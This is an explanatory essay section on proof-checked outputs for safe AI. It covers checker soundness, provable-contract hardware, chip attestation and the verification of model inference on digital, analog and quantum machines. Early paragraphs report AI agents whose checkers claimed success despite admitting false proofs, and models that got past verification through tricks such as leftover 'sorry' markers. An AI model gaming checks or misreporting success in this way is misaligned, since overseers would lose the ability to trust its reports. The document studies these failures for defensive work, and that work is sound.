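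AI agents make this more urgent because they write specifications and checkers as well as proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports on agents that built verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers. In one case, an agent's validator reported complete success even though its rules admitted a false proof. In another, a checker passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict at the end. The agents' own checks had passed both times, and independent reviews or tests found the errors. One agent did catch and report a faulty test of its own, which compared no files because the file names were wrong. The xv6 theorem would hold even for a system that prints nothing, so the two researchers also ran xv6 and typed the command to make sure they had not proved something empty.

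### How far the AI's hardware drops out

Proof-checked outputs are attractive for guaranteed safe AI, and for the verified components that ARIA now funds, because the AI can run on any hardware. A noisy analog chip or an unpredictable GPU may produce worse proofs, but the checker rejects invalid ones. If noise cuts the AI's chance of finding a valid proof from 10% to 5% per attempt, the AI needs 20 attempts on average instead of 10, but a proof that passes is just as good.

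This argument depends on a sound checker. A capable AI with many attempts is also good at finding mistakes in the checker. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen answers for tricks that models used to get past verification, such as leaving in the "sorry" marker. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success. Extra attempts on a poorer chip would give the AI more chances to find such a gap.

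The checker itself needs exact digital hardware. If a noisy machine checked the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof and made an undetected mistake on one line in a million on average, 80% of runs would contain at least one mistake. Conventional processors make far fewer mistakes, and a proof can move from one to another without change.

The checked program is tied more closely to its machine. Ebner needed separate proofs for two instruction sets, RISC-V and x86-64, although the proofs share some parts. For RISC-V he used the official model, and for x86-64 an independent one based on Intel's manual and on how the hardware behaves. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model, which shows that the description of the chip can be wrong too. Their theorem also assumes particular limits on how cores may reorder reads and writes to shared memory, so it does not cover a chip that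 reorders more freely. An analog chip has no instruction set with exact results for such a theorem to refer to.

Designers can remove some of these assumptions. SafeJIT's proof allows every floating-point operation to return any bits. The engine stores all values as 64-bit numbers, and some invalid floating-point results would look like values of another type, such as a memory pointer. Arithmetic can produce these patterns on x86-64 but not on RISC-V. The engine therefore tests each result with integer instructions and replaces the dangerous patterns. This protects memory on both kinds of chip even if the floating-point unit returns wrong results, although the program's answers would then be wrong too.

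If the AI runs on the same computer as the checked program, its hardware can become part of the trusted base again. AI accelerators usually read and write main memory directly, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. seL4's proofs therefore assume that no such device is present or that it works correctly. Processors often have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the proofs for the configurations that the seL4 Foundation lists as verified don't cover it. Running the AI on a separate machine and accepting only its files avoids this problem, though somebody still has to make sure that the deployed computer runs the program that the checker approved.

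### Advice, persuasion and other unprovable outputs

Many AI outputs have no specification that a checker could use. A program can verify that a chatbot's recommended dose is below the published limit for the patient's weight, but not that the diagnosis is correct, that the drug is the right choice or that the patient will understand the instructions.

Persuasion is even harder to specify, because an argument can mislead through its choice of facts even if every sentence is true, and its effect depends on the reader and what they already believe. A specification would have to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, and people disagree about where to draw that line. News summaries, political messages, tutoring and emotional support raise the same difficulty.

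Only some plans can be checked by proof. A checker can confirm that a delivery schedule never sends two carts into the same aisle at once, if the schedule lists times and places and the carts keep to them. It cannot check a business strategy, because the strategy's success depends on customers and competitors for whom nobody has a reliable world model. Even a program may be impossible to prove correct if it has to recognise something, such as a pallet in a camera image, because no formula defines what a pallet looks like. For such programs, engineers instead verify a limited property of the neural network on the machine that runs it.

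## Proofs about the hardware itself

A checked proof that a speed limiter is safe does not protect anyone if a different program controls the cart's motors. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building proof checking into the hardware.

### Provable contracts

Their central proposal is the provable contract, secure hardware that allows a physical action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. They generalise it from smart contracts, blockchain programs that release a payment only when coded conditions hold. On the warehouse cart, the speed limiter would sit in a sealed module on the only wire to the motors, so reprogramming the AI's computer would not remove the limit.

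A GPU would run a program only if it came with a valid proof that it meets the GPU's specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful programs with such proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Higher-level contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by setting the vote needed to amend them.

They apply this to the case of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Chip factories would not sell GPUs without safety checks, GPUs would not run uncertified AI, synthesisers would not make DNA without a proof of safety, and drones would not fly without one. The group would have to get past every barrier in its way. Some contracts need only a simple specification. For example, a GPU could require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens that soon expire, so a regulator could stop it by withholding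 them.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the computer unsafe, and a capable hostile AI may find it. This argument is convincing for a complete description of a machine, where a proof could in principle go through every state. But the lack of a known proof doesn't mean that the machine is unsafe, since a proof may exist that no one has found. A proof also covers only what the description includes, so row-hammer attacks can succeed against software correctly proved safe.

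The description therefore has to include physical attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise rule would determine when the chip warns other devices and when it erases its cryptographic keys (zeroisation). A stolen chip that has erased its keys can't sign messages or decrypt the model it held. Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX already provide protected areas for keys and sensitive data. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker could trigger the erasure on purpose to disable a device, so the cart's brakes would have to work without the keys.

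### Can a proof cover a physical object?

In *Provably Safe AI*, a 2023 talk on the paper, Tegmark explained that "provable" meant that harm is impossible according to the laws of physics. Dickson's objection that proofs work on symbols, not on the world, is especially damaging to this claim because the theorem is supposed to be about a physical object. He writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no engineered system today has a formal guarantee of this kind. Engineers' models of bridges and drones estimate failure rates.

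In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro answered that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. These laws hold up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10. He added that engineers' design rules are based on that physics, and that researchers have begun to write some of them in Lean. A future revision of physicists' theories is unlikely to change how a chip behaves at room temperature. This weakens an older objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a proof might lose its relevance after such a revision.

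Another participant argued more convincingly that nobody derives the behaviour of a device from particle physics. Engineers use separate approximations for semiconductors, friction and fluids, fit them to measurements, and overbuild to suppress the effects that the approximations miss. The participant expected this gap between the approximations and the physics to make formal verification fail. A third replied that physicists know what each approximation leaves out and can check it with a more accurate calculation, but said he probably agreed about formal verification.

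In the same discussion, Omohundro made the narrower claim that engineers should design systems that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break. If engineers have measured how the sensors respond, they could support a theorem that no attacker limited to certain tools can read a key without setting off a sensor. That is much more plausible than the paper's goal of provably detecting every physically possible attack, though a future attacker may not stay within the class.

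### Proving chip designs correct

Chip makers have proved properties of digital designs for decades. An engineer writes a formula that is true exactly when a circuit and its reference description give different outputs, and a solver searches for an input that makes the formula true. If the solver proves that none exists, the circuit matches its description on every input. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, so nobody could test them all. Tegmark and Omohundro write that such solvers were in routine use on chip designs by 2000.

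An error in Intel's Pentium processor shows why companies pay for hardware proofs. In 1994, users found that the processor gave slightly wrong results for some divisions. It calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a table in the division circuit lacked a few entries. Replacing the chips cost Intel about $475 million. The company then funded academic research on formal methods, and its engineers proved that the floating-point unit of a later chip, the Pentium Pro, followed IEEE 754. Murray's rounding bounds for neural networks rely on the same standard.

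Proofs about hardware usually cover only parts of a chip, and engineers test the whole design with random programs. The proofs also treat logic gates as ideal switches, so they don't cover heat or electrical leakage.

### Signed statements from a chip

A correct chip can still run the wrong program. Attestation addresses this by having the chip sign a statement of what it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key. When a program loads, the chip computes the program's hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then signs the hash. Whoever requested the statement checks the signature, confirms that the statement is recent and compares the hash with the approved program's hash.

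*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to protect customers' data. Several servers each hold part of a decryption key and release it only to a machine that passes attestation. For the cart, a proof would show that the limiter meets its specification, and attestation would show that the sealed module runs that limiter.

Attestation depends on trusting the manufacturer and on the key staying secret. *TAO*, which mainly describes a way to check outputs without trusted hardware, lists dependence on a single vendor, information leaks and slower computation as drawbacks of protected areas on chips. Researchers have also published physical attacks that defeat the protections on commercial chips, so a signed statement is weaker evidence when whoever holds the chip has a reason to lie.

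Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a sturdier version for AI chips in a 2025 essay for IFP, a US think tank. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor would encrypt and authenticate the data going in and out, and could block uses that break a rule. If sensors detected tampering, the device would wipe its secrets and disable the chip. A secure update system would let people change the rules later.

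A developer could then prove that a model had passed a particular evaluation without giving the model to an auditor. The chip could also attest to its location or to how much computing was used to train a model. Ammann and Dalrymple suggest the chip might eventually attest that a model had not trained on certain data, such as data useful for biological weapons. They estimate a three-year programme costing about 30 million dollars could produce a prototype mature enough for industry to take over. They think companies won't build it soon enough on their own.

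Most of these statements concern how people made or used a model. A signed record that a model passed a test has all the weaknesses of the test.

### Running the computation again

A user who doesn't trust the provider's chip can check the output instead. This matters for guaranteed safe AI because a theorem about one network doesn't apply to outputs from a different one.

The simplest check is to repeat the computation and compare the results bit by bit. Alves and colleagues built a service that does this. Each request fixes the GPU type, software versions and seed, a number from which the software generates all its random choices. The provider publishes an encrypted record of the answer. If someone disputes the answer, a committee repeats the computation, and the provider loses a deposit if the results differ.

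The team ran a set of 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. Its matrix multiplication kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order, reached 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard ones. No results matched between an H100 and an older A100, because the two round differently. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing until the team switched on error correction. These figures come from the company that sells the service, but anyone with the same GPUs can easily repeat the test.

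Checking an answer requires a full second run, so the service does it only when someone disputes the answer. If somebody checks 1% of answers, a provider that cheats on one answer keeps its gain 99% of the time and loses its deposit 1% of the time, so the deposit has to exceed 99 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. This deters providers who want to save money, but a saboteur who wants one cart to crash may accept the loss.

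### Accepting small differences

Many services use several types of GPU, which rules out exact comparison. Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR, a method that allows for small differences. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and common software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so an honest provider's token can differ from the checker's only because of rounding.

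Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "stop" and 7.30 for "halt". If the provider chose "halt", the gap between them is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the provider chose a token with a total of 4, the gap is 3.31, which suggests a different model or seed. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest providers. It can process a finished text in one pass, typically three to five times as fast as generating it, and the provider does no extra work.

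In the tests, over 98% of tokens from honest providers matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished a model that a provider had secretly reduced to 4 bits from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tests used a false-alarm rate of 1%, so an auditor who checked 10,000 honest batches would wrongly flag about 100. Storing the model's working memory in 8 bits is a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

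A second version detects the 4-bit model from only two tokens. The provider sends a few numbers calculated from the network's internal values, and the checker recomputes them. This confirms that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text, since a dishonest provider could take text from any source and run the right model over it.

Detection gets harder as the range of honest behaviour widens. With one mixture-of-experts model and two types of GPU, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the setting that controls randomness. One honest software package differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit shortcut did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main range. They say users have to decide which differences to accept. Random checks are better at catching shortcuts that affect every answer than sabotage of a single one. If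 an auditor checks one answer in 1,000, a single altered answer has a 99.9% chance of going unchecked.

*TAO* sets a tolerance for each operation in the network. The provider publishes a commitment to its result, and anyone with similar computing power can repeat the work and dispute it. If someone does, the provider splits the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output falls outside the tolerance. They repeat this until one operation remains. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, that takes three rounds.

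The protocol has two kinds of limit for that last operation. One is the largest rounding error that IEEE 754 permits, which is sound but loose. The other comes from measurements on four types of GPU and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for transformers, but it requires a committee with an honest majority to repeat the operation and vote. The researchers tested the protocol with attacks that made changes small enough to stay within the limits. Up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded with the rounding limits alone, but none did with the measured limits, and the protocol rejected no honest results. Stronger attacks may exist. In normal use, the protocol added 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time.

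A safety proof can still hold when the check allows a tolerance. Suppose the neuron's exact score is at least 0.1 and the check accepts any score within 0.02 of it. Even if the provider uses the whole tolerance to lower the score, it is still at least 0.08, which is high enough to make the cart brake.

### Proving the computation cryptographically

With a cryptographic proof, the checker doesn't have to repeat the computation. A simple test shows how. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the test takes three million multiplications instead of the billion needed to multiply A by B. If the arithmetic is exact and uses remainders after division by a large prime, a wrong C almost never passes.

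Practical systems extend such tests to whole networks and compress the evidence into a short proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. The proofs can also hide the provider's weights, which is why people call them zero-knowledge proofs. Producing them is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a language model with 7 billion parameters. An earlier system needs 986 seconds to commit to the computation and 803 to prove it, for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At one pass per token, the earlier system would take about 41 days for a 2,000-token answer. Ammann and Dalrymple call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

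The random test also fails if the provider's chip rounds, because the two sides then differ slightly even when the provider is honest. According to *TAO*, current systems work with whole numbers or fixed-point fractions and cannot prove ordinary GPU computation at scale or accept a range of results. A provider therefore has to prove a converted version of the network, which may give different answers from the floating-point version it normally runs. A network that runs entirely in integers suits these systems much better, because the proof can describe exactly what the chip computes.

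### Analog and quantum machines

| Check | Conventional digital chip | Analog chip | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-running | Works on the same type of chip with fixed software | Fails, because honest runs differ | Fails, because measurements are random |
| Tolerance | Works with a very small tolerance | Possible, but needs a wide tolerance | Possible for probabilities, over many runs |
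| Cryptographic proof | Works for exact arithmetic, at great cost | Covers only the digital steps around the analog array | Needs different protocols |
| Attestation | Covers the program and the weights | Covers the file of weights, not the stored values | Covers the list of gates, not what they did to the qubits |

A digital neuromorphic chip belongs in the first column if it always delivers spikes in the same order.

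On an analog chip, the main problem is the variation among honest results. If programming leaves each of the neuron's stored numbers wrong by about 2%, the worst-corner scores of honest chips spread around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.028. A tolerance of three standard deviations (0.085) would wrongly reject about one honest chip in 370, and every score it accepted would be above 0. A tolerance of four (0.113) would allow scores below 0, so the check could accept a chip that doesn't brake.

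Even the narrower tolerance would miss some cheating. If someone changed the weight 2 to 1.9, the score would fall by 0.05, and most chips altered this way would still pass. On 32-bit digital chips, scores from unaltered chips differ by less than 0.0000001, so the same change would be obvious. Repeating the measurement averages out read noise but not programming errors, and drift changes the range of scores from unaltered chips over time.

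Attestation has a similar gap, because a hash of the weights covers the digital file engineers loaded, not the conductances the devices now hold. The chip could instead measure its own weights, much as Lammie and colleagues' attacker did, and sign the measurements. The user would then have to trust the measuring circuit as well as the signing key.

A checker can test a quantum classifier by comparing how often it gives each result with the correct probability. At the worst corner, the cart's qubit should give a 1 in 55% of runs. With 1,000 runs, the measured share has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so a machine whose noise had lowered the true figure to 52% would often pass the check. With 10,000 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points, and the fault would be clear. The checker must know the correct probability, which an ordinary computer can't calculate for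 large circuits. Cryptographers have designed protocols that let an ordinary computer check a quantum one, but these protocols need far more reliable quantum machines than exist today.

A provable contract avoids most of these difficulties because only the module that checks the action has to be digital and sealed. Young proposes the even simpler barrier of physically limiting a robot's speed, force and reach, just as a circuit breaker responds to current whatever the software does. A mechanical governor that kept the cart below 1.5 metres per second would work the same way with any kind of chip.

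Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about the devices themselves, and their list of open problems includes two things such proofs still need. One is formal verification for quantum computing. The other is a way to bound the error when engineers describe a physical device as a computation. For an analog chip, that bound currently has to come from measuring the chip.
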